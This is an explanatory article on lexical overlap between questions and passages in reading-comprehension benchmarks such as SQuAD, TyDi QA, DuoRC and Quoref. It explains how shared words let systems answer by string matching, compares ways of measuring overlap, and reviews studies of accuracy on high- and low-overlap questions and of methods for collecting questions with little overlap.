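# Lexical overlap in reading-comprehension benchmarks and the rewriting of questions to remove it

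## How shared words can give away an answer

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of passages with questions and accepted answers, which researchers use to score and compare computer systems. Lexical overlap is the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage, or in the sentence that contains the answer. When overlap is high, a system can often succeed by string matching, which means taking its answer from the text that shares the most words with the question. String matching is then a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. A score that depends on it overstates how well the system reads. Some researchers therefore rewrite the questions, removing shared words or replacing them with synonyms, pronouns and descriptions.

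### The task and its scores

Benchmarks differ in the form of answer they require. The survey *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) illustrates the forms with the passage "Einstein was born in 1879" and the question "When was Einstein born?" In the extractive form, the system must copy a span of words from the passage, here "1879". In the multiple-choice form, it must pick from a short list, such as 1879 and 1880, and is scored by accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

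Much of the research on overlap uses an extractive benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built it from 536 Wikipedia articles and 107,785 questions, each with an answer that is a span of the accompanying paragraph. They score systems in two ways, and both disregard punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the words in the system's answer that occur in the accepted one, with recall, the fraction of the words in the accepted answer that the system returned:

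F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Not counting "the", the accepted answer has four words, and the system returned two of them and nothing else. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is zero. If a question has several accepted answers, the scorer takes the highest F1 among them, then averages over all questions.

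The monsoon pair comes from two people who answered the same SQuAD question. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested human performance by scoring one person's answers against those of others. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches came from disagreement about where a phrase should begin or end. Neither score measures how a person or a system found the span.

### String matching on one question

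*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from SQuAD's article on the James Bond film *Spectre*: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage begins with hackers targeting Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and releasing details of confidential e-mails between Sony executives. The next sentence describes memos about the film's production, and the last concerns a statement from Eon Productions, the company that makes the Bond films.

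A string matcher first discards stop words, which are very common words such as *did*, *into* and *the*. It then cuts the remaining words down to their stems, so that *e-mail* matches *e-mails*. This leaves *hackers*, *get*, *Sony*, *Pictures*, *e-mail* and *system* from the question. In the opening sentence, *hackers*, *Pictures* and *e-mails* occur once each and *Sony* occurs twice, which makes five matches. Sugawara and colleagues report zero for each of the other sentences. (The full sentence about memos ends with a mention of Sony's frustration, so a program that splits off the possessive would find one match there, but the ranking would stay the same.) The matcher therefore picks the opening sentence and, because the question begins with *when*, looks for a date in it. The only date is November 2014, which is the accepted answer in the SQuAD record on Hugging Face.

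This procedure works without any knowledge of what a hacker is. The passage does not state when the hackers got into the e-mail system. A reader has to infer the break-in from the date of the attack and the mention of stolen e-mails, but the matcher gets full marks without that inference.

Another question about the same passage shares far fewer words with the sentence that contains its answer: "Who was responsible for leaks of Sony movie projects?" The answer, "hackers", is again in the opening sentence, but the question has *leaks* instead of *released details* and *movie* instead of *film*. The opening sentence now scores three, two of them from the repeated *Sony*, and the sentence about memos scores two, from *Sony's* and *project*. If the matcher counted each distinct word once, the sentences would tie. The sentence about memos also names a person, the screenwriter John Logan, who could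 be mistaken for the answer to a *who* question.

A system that finds the right sentence must still pick out the answer within it. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple baseline that kept only candidate phrases from the sentences that overlapped most with the question, then chose among them by counting shared words in a moving window of text. It reached 12.5% exact match and 19.7% F1 on SQuAD's test questions. Their stronger system, a statistical model with features for shared words, grammar and phrase type, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but reached only 40.4% exact match. Word matching helps on a benchmark when a second cue, such as the kind of phrase that a *when* question calls for, narrows the sentence down to a span.

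### Where the repeated words come from

SQuAD's questions share words with its passages largely because of how people wrote them. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed paid online workers a paragraph and asked for up to five questions about it in around four minutes. The workers typed each question and highlighted its answer in the text. Rogers and colleagues call these "probing" questions because the writer already knows the answer and wants to test someone else. People seeking information usually have not seen the text that contains it, so they choose their words without drawing on that text.

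To reduce this overlap, the SQuAD interface reminded workers above every paragraph to avoid the paragraph's words and phrases, and it disabled copying and pasting. These measures worked in part. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that in a third of them the main correspondences between question and answer sentence were synonyms. But a synonym can leave most of the overlap in place. In one of their examples, the question is "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?", and the answer sentence states that the Rankine cycle "is sometimes referred to as" a practical Carnot cycle. The writer replaced the verb and kept *Rankine*, *cycle* and *sometimes*. A technical name has no everyday synonym, so a question that avoided it would need a roundabout description.

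Counts across benchmarks fit this account. In SQuAD, Sugawara and colleagues found the answer in the sentence with the most question words for 76.3% of questions. The average passage has 5.2 sentences, so a sentence picked at random would hold the answer about one time in five. The figure was 52.6% for NarrativeQA, a benchmark of stories whose question writers read the summary that serves as the passage. It was 20.5% for TriviaQA, which takes its questions from trivia and quizzes written without the passage. Passage length does not explain this gap, since the passages average 27.6 sentences in NarrativeQA and 28.5 in TriviaQA. But the gap cannot be due only to whether the writers saw the passage. The two benchmarks also differ in genre and answer form, and Sugawara and colleagues judged that ten of the sixty TriviaQA questions they checked by hand could not be answered from the passage.

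Overlap in the data would matter less if systems had no easy way to use it. Neural networks do have one, in an operation called attention, which lets the representation of one word draw on those of others. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For a question word with vector q and passage words with vectors p₁ to pₙ, the simplest form of attention multiplies q with each passage vector (the dot product) and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

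weight of pⱼ = exp(q · pⱼ) / [exp(q · p₁) + … + exp(q · pₙ)]

Among vectors of equal length, the one identical to q has the largest dot product with q. Two occurrences of *hackers* start with the same vector, so a network that compares the starting vectors directly gives the repeated word a high weight. Synonyms tend to have similar vectors, so they also receive some weight, but less. Real networks multiply the vectors by learned numbers before comparing them and also mix in the surrounding words, so training can strengthen or weaken this preference.

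There is some evidence that models show a preference for overlap in practice. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions that could be solved using either overlap or particular words that occur unusually often in correct options. The models relied more on overlap early in training but later came to prefer the other shortcut. The paper suggests that attention may equip such models to recognise overlap before they learn anything about the benchmark. The experiment did not isolate this effect, so the explanation is a conjecture, and the models are small and old by current standards.

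### Measures of overlap

Researchers measure overlap in several ways, and the choice can put the same question at opposite ends of the scale. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, use a simple ratio. With Q for the words of the question and C for those of the passage (the "context"), it is

overlap ratio = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|

or the number of question words that occur anywhere in the passage, divided by the length of the question. They keep stop words, on the ground that these too help a system to locate the answer. Their worked figures come out only if punctuation marks count as words. For "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" they report 4/14, and the four matches are *in*, *have*, *iPods* and the comma.

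Sugawara and colleagues work sentence by sentence, with stems and without stop words, as in the Sony example:

match count of a sentence = number of words in it whose stem is also the stem of a content word in the question

The sentence with the highest count is called the "most similar sentence", and it matters whether that sentence contains the answer. The 2022 paper by Shinoda and colleagues defines the same term differently, as the sentence that shares the longest unbroken run of words with the question. For multiple-choice questions, the paper instead calculates the fraction of each option's words that also occur in the passage or the question. The shortcut is to choose the option with the highest fraction.

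A stricter definition comes from Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They reduce words to lemmas, or dictionary forms, and discard both function words and proper names. With L(Q) and L(C) for the sets of lemmas that remain, their measure is

lemma overlap = |L(Q) ∩ L(C)| / min(|L(Q)|, |L(C)|)

The denominator is the size of the smaller set, which in reading comprehension is nearly always the question's.

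ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. Its precision can serve as a measure of overlap if the question takes the place of the machine's summary and the passage that of the human one:

ROUGE-N precision = matching runs of N words / all runs of N words in the question

A run counts as matching at most as many times as it occurs in the passage. With N = 1, the score is close to the overlap ratio of Shinoda and colleagues, except that it has this cap and the usual ROUGE program removes punctuation. With N = 2, only copied pairs of neighbouring words count, so the score rises when the writer copies whole phrases. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that the question and passage share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

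Two SQuAD questions from the 2021 paper by Shinoda and colleagues show how much measures of overlap can differ. "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" comes with a passage about business uses of the iPod. The answer, "Glasgow, Scotland", is in the second sentence, which mentions the Royal and Western Infirmaries there. The other question is "Prior to Manning, who was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl?" Its three-sentence passage states that Peyton Manning was the first quarterback to lead two teams to multiple Super Bowls, that he is the oldest quarterback to play in one, and that John Elway held the previous record. The answer is John Elway.

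| Measure | Infirmaries question | Manning question |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio, whole passage | 5/8 = 0.62 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| Match count, sentence by sentence | 0, **3** | 4, 5, **2** |
| Lemma overlap, without names | 0/1 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 5/7 = 0.71 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| ROUGE-2 precision | 3/6 = 0.50 | 7/13 = 0.54 |

The answer sentence's count is in bold. The lemma counts treat *Royal and Western Infirmaries*, *Manning* and *Super Bowl* as names and *prior* as a content word.

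For the Infirmaries question, the overlap ratio is 0.62 and the lemma overlap is zero. Lemma overlap leaves out the name, so the only word left to compare is *locate*, which the passage does not contain. A researcher who filtered a benchmark by lemma overlap would therefore class this question as having no overlap, even though a string matcher can use the name to find the answer sentence.

The Manning question is the opposite case, because its overlap is high but the shared words don't give away the answer. Its overlap ratio of 0.88 is one of the highest a natural question could reach, and every word except *prior* occurs somewhere in the passage. Most of those words, however, are in the sentence about Manning's own record, which scores five, while the sentence about Elway scores two, so a string matcher would choose the wrong sentence. The longest shared run, "to play in a Super Bowl", points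 to the same wrong sentence. To answer correctly, a reader has to connect *prior to* with *the past record*.

The share of a question's words that appear anywhere in the passage can be compared between questions of different lengths, but it does not show where in the passage those words are. It also tends to rise with the length of the passage, since a long text is likely to contain *in*, *the* and *was* whatever the question. Counting the shared words in each sentence is closer to what a string matcher does, so it is a better guide to whether shared words give away the answer. However, it only picks out a sentence and gives no common scale for comparing questions. The meaning of a reported accuracy on "low-overlap" questions depends on which definition was used.

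### Shortcuts that do not need shared words

Removing every shared word still leaves two other shortcuts. One is answer-type matching, in which a system returns the only phrase in the passage that fits the question word. When Sugawara and colleagues gave a neural system only the word "When" from the Sony question, it still answered "November 2014". This shortcut works just as well on a rewritten question that keeps *when*.

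The answer-position shortcut relies on where answers tend to be. Shinoda and colleagues (2022) describe how models trained only on examples whose answers lie in the first sentence learn to take answers from there. Rewording the question does not change the answer's position.

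## Accuracy on high-overlap and low-overlap questions in existing benchmarks

The simplest way to test whether overlap raises scores is to sort an existing benchmark's questions by overlap and compare a system's scores on the high-overlap and low-overlap groups. Most of these comparisons date from 2018 to 2022 and concern neural networks that current language models have long outperformed, so their figures are out of date. Systems usually scored higher on high-overlap questions in extractive benchmarks, but not in several multiple-choice benchmarks.

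### Sorting by the most similar sentence

Sugawara and colleagues made the broadest comparison, across twelve benchmarks. They sorted questions by whether the answer was in the sentence that contained the most question words. They then tested two neural networks from 2017, using Bidirectional Attention Flow (BiDAF) on benchmarks with span or free-text answers and the Gated-Attention Reader on multiple-choice benchmarks.

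| Benchmark | Score used | Questions with answer in most similar sentence | Score on these | Score on the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia paragraphs) | F1 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 | +14.2 |
| AddSent (SQuAD with a misleading sentence added) | F1 | 65.7% | 58.2 | 35.5 | +22.7 |
| NewsQA (CNN articles) | F1 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 | +6.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia and quizzes) | F1 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 | +19.9 |
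| QAngaroo (database entries with a blank) | F1 | 4.2% | 49.2 | 49.3 | −0.1 |
| MS MARCO (web search queries) | ROUGE-L | 18.6% | 39.0 | 35.8 | +3.1 |
| NarrativeQA (story summaries) | ROUGE-L | 52.6% | 45.2 | 42.0 | +3.2 |
| MCTest (short stories) | accuracy | 33.5% | 33.1 | 34.9 | −1.8 |
| RACE (English exams) | accuracy | 23.2% | 40.8 | 43.3 | −2.5 |
| MCScript (stories of everyday activities) | accuracy | 17.7% | 74.0 | 75.8 | −1.8 |
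| ARC Easy (school science exams) | accuracy | 48.7% | 47.5 | 40.4 | +7.1 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | accuracy | 34.8% | 31.6 | 29.4 | +2.2 |

Exact match shows the same pattern on the extractive benchmarks, at 71.4% against 56.6% on SQuAD, 42.9% against 37.8% on NewsQA, and 58.0% against 40.4% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA figures are the least certain because the set had only 430 questions, about 88 of which had the answer in the most similar sentence.

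Despite these large gaps, BiDAF does more than match strings. A system that always took its answer from the sentence most similar to the question would score close to zero on questions whose answers lie elsewhere, but BiDAF reached an F1 of 66.4 on those questions in SQuAD. Its F1 on all of SQuAD was 77.2. If the two groups of questions were alike in every other respect, having the answer in the most similar sentence would account for about 11 points of that total.

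BiDAF also failed in many cases to use the shared words when they would have led it to the sentence containing the answer. Sugawara and colleagues deleted every sentence except the one most similar to the question, then scored BiDAF again on the questions whose answers were in that sentence. A string matcher would have gained nothing from the deletion, but BiDAF's F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 on NewsQA, where an article averages 30 sentences. On SQuAD it rose only from 80.6 to 82.8.

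On MCTest, RACE and MCScript the difference was slightly negative. Chance could explain this, because the samples are small and the standard errors of the three differences are between 1.7 and 3.5 points. There are probably two reasons why no positive gap appeared. First, the Gated-Attention Reader made little use of the questions, so it had little chance to match their words. On MCTest, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 34.3% with the whole question and 34.9% with only the first word. Second, the sorting was less exact. A multiple-choice answer need not occur in the passage, so Sugawara and colleagues treated the span with the highest ROUGE-L score against the correct option as the answer. The study changed the system and the question format together, so we cannot tell from its results which of them removed the gap.

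### Sorting by overlap with the whole passage

Shinoda and colleagues (2021) divided SQuAD questions into two groups at an overlap ratio of 0.3. The overlap ratio is the share of a question's words that occur anywhere in the passage. They trained two sizes of BERT on SQuAD, one with 110 million parameters and one with 340 million.

| Model and question set | Exact match, overlap 0.3 or less | Exact match, overlap above 0.3 | Difference |
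|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development set | 72.31 | 80.74 | 8.43 |
| BERT-base, test set | 70.88 | 73.22 | 2.34 |
| BERT-large, development set | 78.72 | 87.06 | 8.34 |
| BERT-large, test set | 77.93 | 79.33 | 1.40 |

The accuracy gap between high-overlap and low-overlap questions is less than a third as large on the test set as on the development set. Most of the change comes from the high-overlap questions. BERT-base scored 7.5 points lower on these in the test set than in the development set, but only 1.4 points lower on the low-overlap questions.

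Part of the general fall in scores probably comes from the answer keys. The sizes of the sets suggest that the development set is SQuAD's original one, for which several people answered each question, while the test set comes from the original training data, which has one accepted answer per question. A model that picks a slightly different but equally good span is then more likely to be marked wrong on the test set. But this should lower scores on both high-overlap and low-overlap questions, so it does not explain why the low-overlap score barely moved.

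Chance may explain some of the rest. The overall scores are so close to the high-overlap scores that the low-overlap group must be small, about 5% of the development set and 7% of the test set, or roughly 500 and 800 questions. At those sizes, the standard error of the low-overlap score is about 2 points on the development set and 1.6 on the test set. The development gap is therefore much larger than chance would produce, but the test gap could be zero. The two sets also use different articles, and people may have written different kinds of questions about them. BERT-large shows the same pattern, but it answered the same questions, so its results add little evidence about why the sets differ.

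The overlap ratio can also hide a model's reliance on shared words. When asked about the oldest quarterback before Manning, the baseline BERT model answered from the sentence about Manning's own record, as a string matcher would. This error is a sign of word matching, but because the question has high overlap, it lowers accuracy on the high-overlap group and narrows the gap between that group and the low-overlap one.

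Questions with no answer in the passage help to separate reliance on overlap from the general ease of a question. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained one BERT-base model on each of five benchmarks that include such questions and tested every model on all five. Answerable questions that more models got right had higher overlap with the passage. But when unanswerable questions had high overlap, fewer models recognised that there was no answer. If high-overlap questions were simply easier, models should do better on both kinds. The reversal fits a model that treats shared words as a sign that the answer is nearby. It is not conclusive, because an unanswerable question that closely imitates the passage may also mislead a careful reader.

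A good score on an unfamiliar benchmark does not rule out this habit, because a model can carry it from one benchmark to another. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared scores on unfamiliar question-answering data with documented cases of shortcut use, and challenged the common assumption that such data exposes it.

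Another measure of overlap gives less weight to common words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights a word more heavily the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. A question and a passage each become a list of such weights, q and c, and their cosine similarity is

similarity = (q · c) / (length of q × length of c)

which is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if their weights are proportional. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, used this measure on two benchmarks with four large models of the BERT family. On the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, a later version that also has unanswerable ones, the models scored lower when similarity was lower. "In what year did Savery patent his steam pump?" has a similarity above 0.6 to its passage, which states that in 1698 Thomas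 Savery patented a steam pump. "Which country was the last to receive the disease?" has one below 0.1. Its passage states that the disease finally spread to northwestern Russia, and a reader needs to know that Russia is a country.

Kwon and colleagues found no clear relation on the other benchmark, ReCoRD, which takes its passages from the news and asks the system to fill a blank in a sentence with one of the names in the passage. ReCoRD's similarity scores cover a narrower range, with fewer than 1% of questions above 0.4, so a trend would be harder to see. Word matching may also be of little use on these questions. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, annotated 50 ReCoRD questions and found synonyms or paraphrases in 58% of them. They found that 38% could be answered only by ruling out every other candidate.

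### Overlap cues in the benchmarks themselves

Schlegel and colleagues also measured how well shared words pick out the sentences that a reader needs, which does not require scoring a question-answering system at all. They took 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and marked the sentences that contain evidence for the answer. They then described every sentence of the passage by five numbers:

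- how many words it shares with the question
- the length of the longest run of words it shares with the question
- whether it is the only sentence to contain some word of the question
- whether it is the only sentence to contain some pair of neighbouring words from the question
- its position in the passage

The researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict the evidence sentences for each question in a benchmark. They trained the model on all the other questions each time. Precision is the share of sentences the model chose that were evidence, and recall is the share of evidence sentences that it chose.

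| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| MultiRC | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| ReCoRD | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| NewsQA | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| MS MARCO | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The cues recover more than half of the evidence sentences in every benchmark, but outside DROP most of the sentences they select are wrong. Schlegel and colleagues report scores well above guessing even on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, where each question comes with additional documents that share many of its words. The F1 scores do not measure overlap alone, because position is one of the five features and precision depends on how many of a passage's sentences count as evidence, which differs between benchmarks. The experiment also does not show whether any real system uses these cues. On HotpotQA, a neural network trained to find the evidence reached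 0.66, compared with the regression's 0.26, so it must have used more than these five features.

HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which are designed to require facts from more than one paragraph. One asks for the 2010 population of a city described only as 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A system is meant to learn from one article that the city is Smyrna, Georgia, and then find its population in another. But it can skip the first step, because "2010" occurs in only one sentence of the passages, and that sentence gives the population.

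Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, wrote a rule to count such cases automatically. It takes the five words on each side of the answer, drops the stop words and calls the remaining set S. The words of S that also occur in the question form a set O. The rule flags a question if

|O| ≥ 2 and |O| / |S| ≥ 0.65

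Ho and colleagues chose these thresholds using 40 examples they had labelled by hand. They applied the rule to bridge questions, in which the reader has to identify something in one paragraph and then look it up in another. The rule flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a small version of HotpotQA and 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose makers generated the questions from templates and a database. Ho and colleagues do not compare scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

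The rule is also sensitive to small choices, such as whether the window can cross a sentence boundary. In the Smyrna example, the answer, 51,271, ends its sentence. The words before it are "city had a population of", and the next sentence begins "The U.S. Census Bureau estimated". Without stop words, S has six members, and two of them, *city* and *population*, are in the question. The ratio is 2/6, so the rule does not flag the question. If the window stopped at the end of the sentence, the ratio would be 2/2 and the rule would flag it. Neither window includes "2010", the word that identifies the answer sentence.

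### Recent language models

There appear to be no published results for language models from 2025 or 2026 on a reading-comprehension benchmark split by overlap. A 2022 finding by Bandel and colleagues gives some reason to expect smaller accuracy gaps between high-overlap and low-overlap questions. Larger models and models trained for longer used overlap much less often, in reading comprehension and in other tasks. But on Shinoda and colleagues' split of SQuAD, BERT-large had almost the same gap on the development set as BERT-base, though both models are tiny by current standards.

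The nearest recent evidence comes from document search, where the task is to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) examines re-rankers, models that reorder the passages found by a first search. The study sorted cases by BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The re-rankers were generally good at identifying the right passage when it resembled the query closely enough, but prone to mistakes when it did not. The SQuAD comparisons use the same kind of split and show a gap in the same direction. However, many of the low-scoring cases had other problems, either distracting passages or right passages that made little sense without the rest of their document.

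Two studies of language models as relevance judges reached different conclusions about the effect of shared words. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), the models wrongly accepted many irrelevant passages, and inspection suggested that they did so because the passages contained words from the query. The study also tested this directly by inserting query words at random positions into passages that did not answer the query. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found no strong link between wrong acceptances and BM25 score for three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. However, that comparison used only irrelevant documents ranked among the first hundred search results. Most of these probably already shared many words with the query, which would make a link hard to detect. Judging relevance is also easier than finding an answer, and these models date from 2024,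 so neither result shows how a current model would do on low-overlap reading questions.

### Other differences between the two groups

A gap in accuracy between high-overlap and low-overlap questions is only a correlation. Questions that share few words with the passage may also need more inference or outside knowledge, or may be badly written, and any of these could lower accuracy by itself.

Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if its answer was not in the most similar sentence and the system scored zero on it when given only its first two words, and easy otherwise. They drew 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each of the twelve benchmarks and labelled all 720 by hand, without knowing which group a question came from. In SQuAD, 22 of the easy questions were valid, of which 13 needed only word matching and 5 needed knowledge of the world. Of the 23 valid hard questions, 5 needed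 only word matching and 11 needed knowledge of the world. Word matching was more common among the easy questions in ten of the twelve benchmarks, and knowledge was more common among the hard ones, also in ten. Among the multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC Easy had the highest share of word matching in its easy questions, at 71%, and was the only one with a clear gap in the earlier comparison.

These differences alone could produce a gap. Suppose that a system makes no use of overlap, and that it answers 85% of questions correctly if they need no outside knowledge and 60% if they do. With the shares of knowledge questions found in SQuAD, 23% and 48%, its scores would be

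easy questions: 0.77 × 85 + 0.23 × 60 ≈ 79

hard questions: 0.52 × 85 + 0.48 × 60 ≈ 73

The two accuracies are invented, but the six-point gap would look just like a sign of string matching.

Scores on the hard questions were much lower, with an F1 of 45.2 on SQuAD and an accuracy of 4.3% on MCTest. Part of that drop comes from how Sugawara and colleagues defined the group, which excludes every question the system got right from two words, including lucky guesses. Random guessing on MCTest would score 25%, so difficulty alone cannot explain a score of 4.3%. Across all the annotated questions, BiDAF's score had a correlation of −0.288 with the need for knowledge and 0.266 with word matching. A correlation of that size accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, so most of it has other sources.

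Kwon and colleagues found a similar difference among low-overlap questions. Among SQuAD questions with a similarity below 0.2, they compared those that the models answered correctly with those that they got wrong. About 22% to 25% of the correctly answered questions needed commonsense knowledge, compared with about half of those answered wrongly. Both sets had low overlap, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

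In a further experiment, Kwon and colleagues used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to add the missing knowledge to the text. Scores rose significantly on the questions that the models had got wrong. This suggests that missing knowledge was the obstacle, but the gain may also have come from greater lexical overlap. If a ConceptNet fact linked a word in a SQuAD question to a word in the passage, the program wrote the passage's word into the question.

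Faulty questions can be more common in one group than the other. Sugawara and colleagues judged one of the 30 easy SQuAD questions ambiguous, against four of the 30 hard ones. In ARC Easy, the passage did not support an answer for one easy question and nine hard ones. NewsQA, however, had more ambiguous questions in its easy group than in its hard group. One NewsQA question asks for the name of a flight and accepts only "93", so a system that answers "Flight 93" gets no credit on exact match. Schlegel and colleagues classed the expected answers to 32% of their NewsQA sample and 34% of their MS MARCO sample as debatable.

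One question can have several of these problems. Shinoda and colleagues give the SQuAD example "In what year did Chinese Foxconn emplyees kill themselves?", with the misspelling in the original. Its overlap ratio is 0.2, and correcting the spelling would raise it to 0.3, because *employees* occurs in the passage. The accepted answer is 2010, when a number of workers "committed suicide". But in the passage another employee "killed himself in 2009", and the baseline BERT model answered 2009. The model may have failed to connect *kill* with *committed suicide*, or matched *kill* with *killed*, or the question itself may be at fault because 2009 partly answers it. The model correctly answered another low-overlap question, "When did the BBC first change studios?", which has a ratio of 0.25, with the date on which "the studio moved to larger quarters".

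One remedy is to label each question by what it requires and compare high and low overlap only among questions with the same requirements. This labelling takes a lot of work, and the language models of 2024 could not do it reliably. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) tested whether models including GPT-4o could label each statement by how many sentences of evidence it depends on and whether it paraphrases the passage, reorders its phrases or requires an inference. The models detected paraphrases consistently but did poorly at counting evidence sentences and spotting reordered phrases, even on items they had answered correctly.

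## Benchmarks that collect low-overlap questions from the start

Sorting an existing benchmark by overlap can leave few low-overlap questions, and these often differ from the rest in other ways. Some researchers have instead collected new questions by methods meant to make string matching fail. They hide the answer text from the people who write the questions, reject questions that a model can already answer, or write wrong options that resemble the passage as closely as the right one does. The model scores below are from 2018 to 2021, so they are out of date but useful for comparing these methods.

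### Writers who have not seen the answer

Natural Questions consists of searches that people typed into Google before seeing an answer. According to *ReQA* (2019), the dataset includes queries for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results, and annotators then looked for an answer on that page. They found a short answer for roughly 36% of more than 320,000 questions.

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected questions in 11 languages. The researchers showed each writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the writer wanted answered and that the prompt did not answer. Given a prompt about apples, for example, a writer might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then used Google to search Wikipedia for each question, and annotators looked for an answer in the top article.

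English questions in TyDi QA share fewer words with the text around their answers than those in XQuAD, which come from SQuAD. Clark and colleagues counted the words each question shared with a 200-character window around its answer, and the average was 0.38 for TyDi QA and 1.52 for XQuAD. Question length explains part of this fourfold difference, since TyDi QA's English questions average 7.1 words and SQuAD's about 10. Relative to length, the overlap in XQuAD is about three times as high.

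The count also misses some matches in languages where words change form. One Russian question asks how far Uranus is from Earth, and its passage names both planets, but with different case endings from those in the question. Overlap with the whole article may also be higher, because a search engine tends to return pages that contain the words of the query.

Clark and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that hiding the answer from question writers makes word matching less useful. TF-IDF search did well on benchmarks whose writers had seen the answer, while more powerful models did better on the others. Clark and colleagues note that by 2020 SQuAD was mostly solved and Natural Questions was not. That is weaker evidence, because Natural Questions also has longer texts, unanswerable questions and more disagreement about answers. One person's short answers reached an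 F1 of only 57 on it when scored against those of five other people. People who do not know the answer also tend to ask vaguer questions. "What is sugar made from?" could be a request for a chemical formula or the names of plants.

### Questions from one text, answers from another

*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) paired questions written from one text with answers taken from another. It uses 7,680 pairs of film plots, each with one version from Wikipedia and a usually longer one from the film database IMDb. Workers wrote 85,773 question-answer pairs from the shorter version. Two or three weeks later, a largely different group looked for answers to the same questions in the longer version, which gave another 100,316 items, for a total of 186,089. The second set is larger because some Wikipedia plots matched two films, an original and its remake.

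The change of text did reduce overlap. The longest sequence of content words that a question shared with the plot covered 38% of the question's length in the same version and 21% in the other version. Saha and colleagues tested BiDAF, the neural network from the SQuAD comparisons, on questions whose answer was a span of the plot:

| Text given to BiDAF | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same version, whole plot | 57.5 |
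| Other version, whole plot | 26.3 |
| Other version, only sentences that match the question | 35.1 |
| Other version, only a stretch of text around the answer | about 39.4 |

Scores on the two whole plots differ by 31 points, but not all of that gap comes from wording. The longer plots average 926 words and the shorter ones 580. For the last row, Saha and colleagues cut the longer plots to about the length of the shorter ones, keeping the part with the answer. This narrows the gap by about 13 points, to 18. They conclude that length is not the main cause of the gap, but they compared this result with the already shortened text in the third row rather than with the whole longer plot.

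The training data also explains some of the gap. BiDAF scored 36.8 on the other-version questions after training on same-version questions, but only 27.6 after training on other-version questions. The other-version data was apparently harder to learn from, perhaps because its answers were less reliable.

The test behind the table included only questions with an answer in the plot, so missing answers cannot explain the gaps. Missing answers do affect the full test set, where the scores were 50.6 and 16.3. Workers marked 13% of the questions unanswerable from the longer plot and answered another 37% in their own words, while BiDAF can only copy spans. Only 40.7% of questions kept the same answer in both versions. Some answers differ only in wording, such as "using his wife's gun" and "with Dana's handgun", where Dana is the wife. Others differ because the two plots contain different information,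 so a question written for one plot can be a worse question for the other.

### A model that rejects easy questions

Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, let the question writers see the passage but used a model to screen their questions. Quoref has more than 24,000 questions about 4,700 Wikipedia paragraphs, meant to require coreference resolution, which is working out which expressions refer to the same thing. As the writers worked, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer each question. Writers could submit a question only if the model's answer differed from theirs.

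Many of the resulting questions still share words with the passage, but those words are not next to the answer. For example, one paragraph introduces *tzykanion*, a Byzantine game now known as polo, and later states that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". The question is "What is the Byzantine name of the game that Emperor Basil I excelled at?" A string matcher would find the sentence about Basil, but that sentence doesn't name the game, so a reader has to trace *it* back to *tzykanion*.

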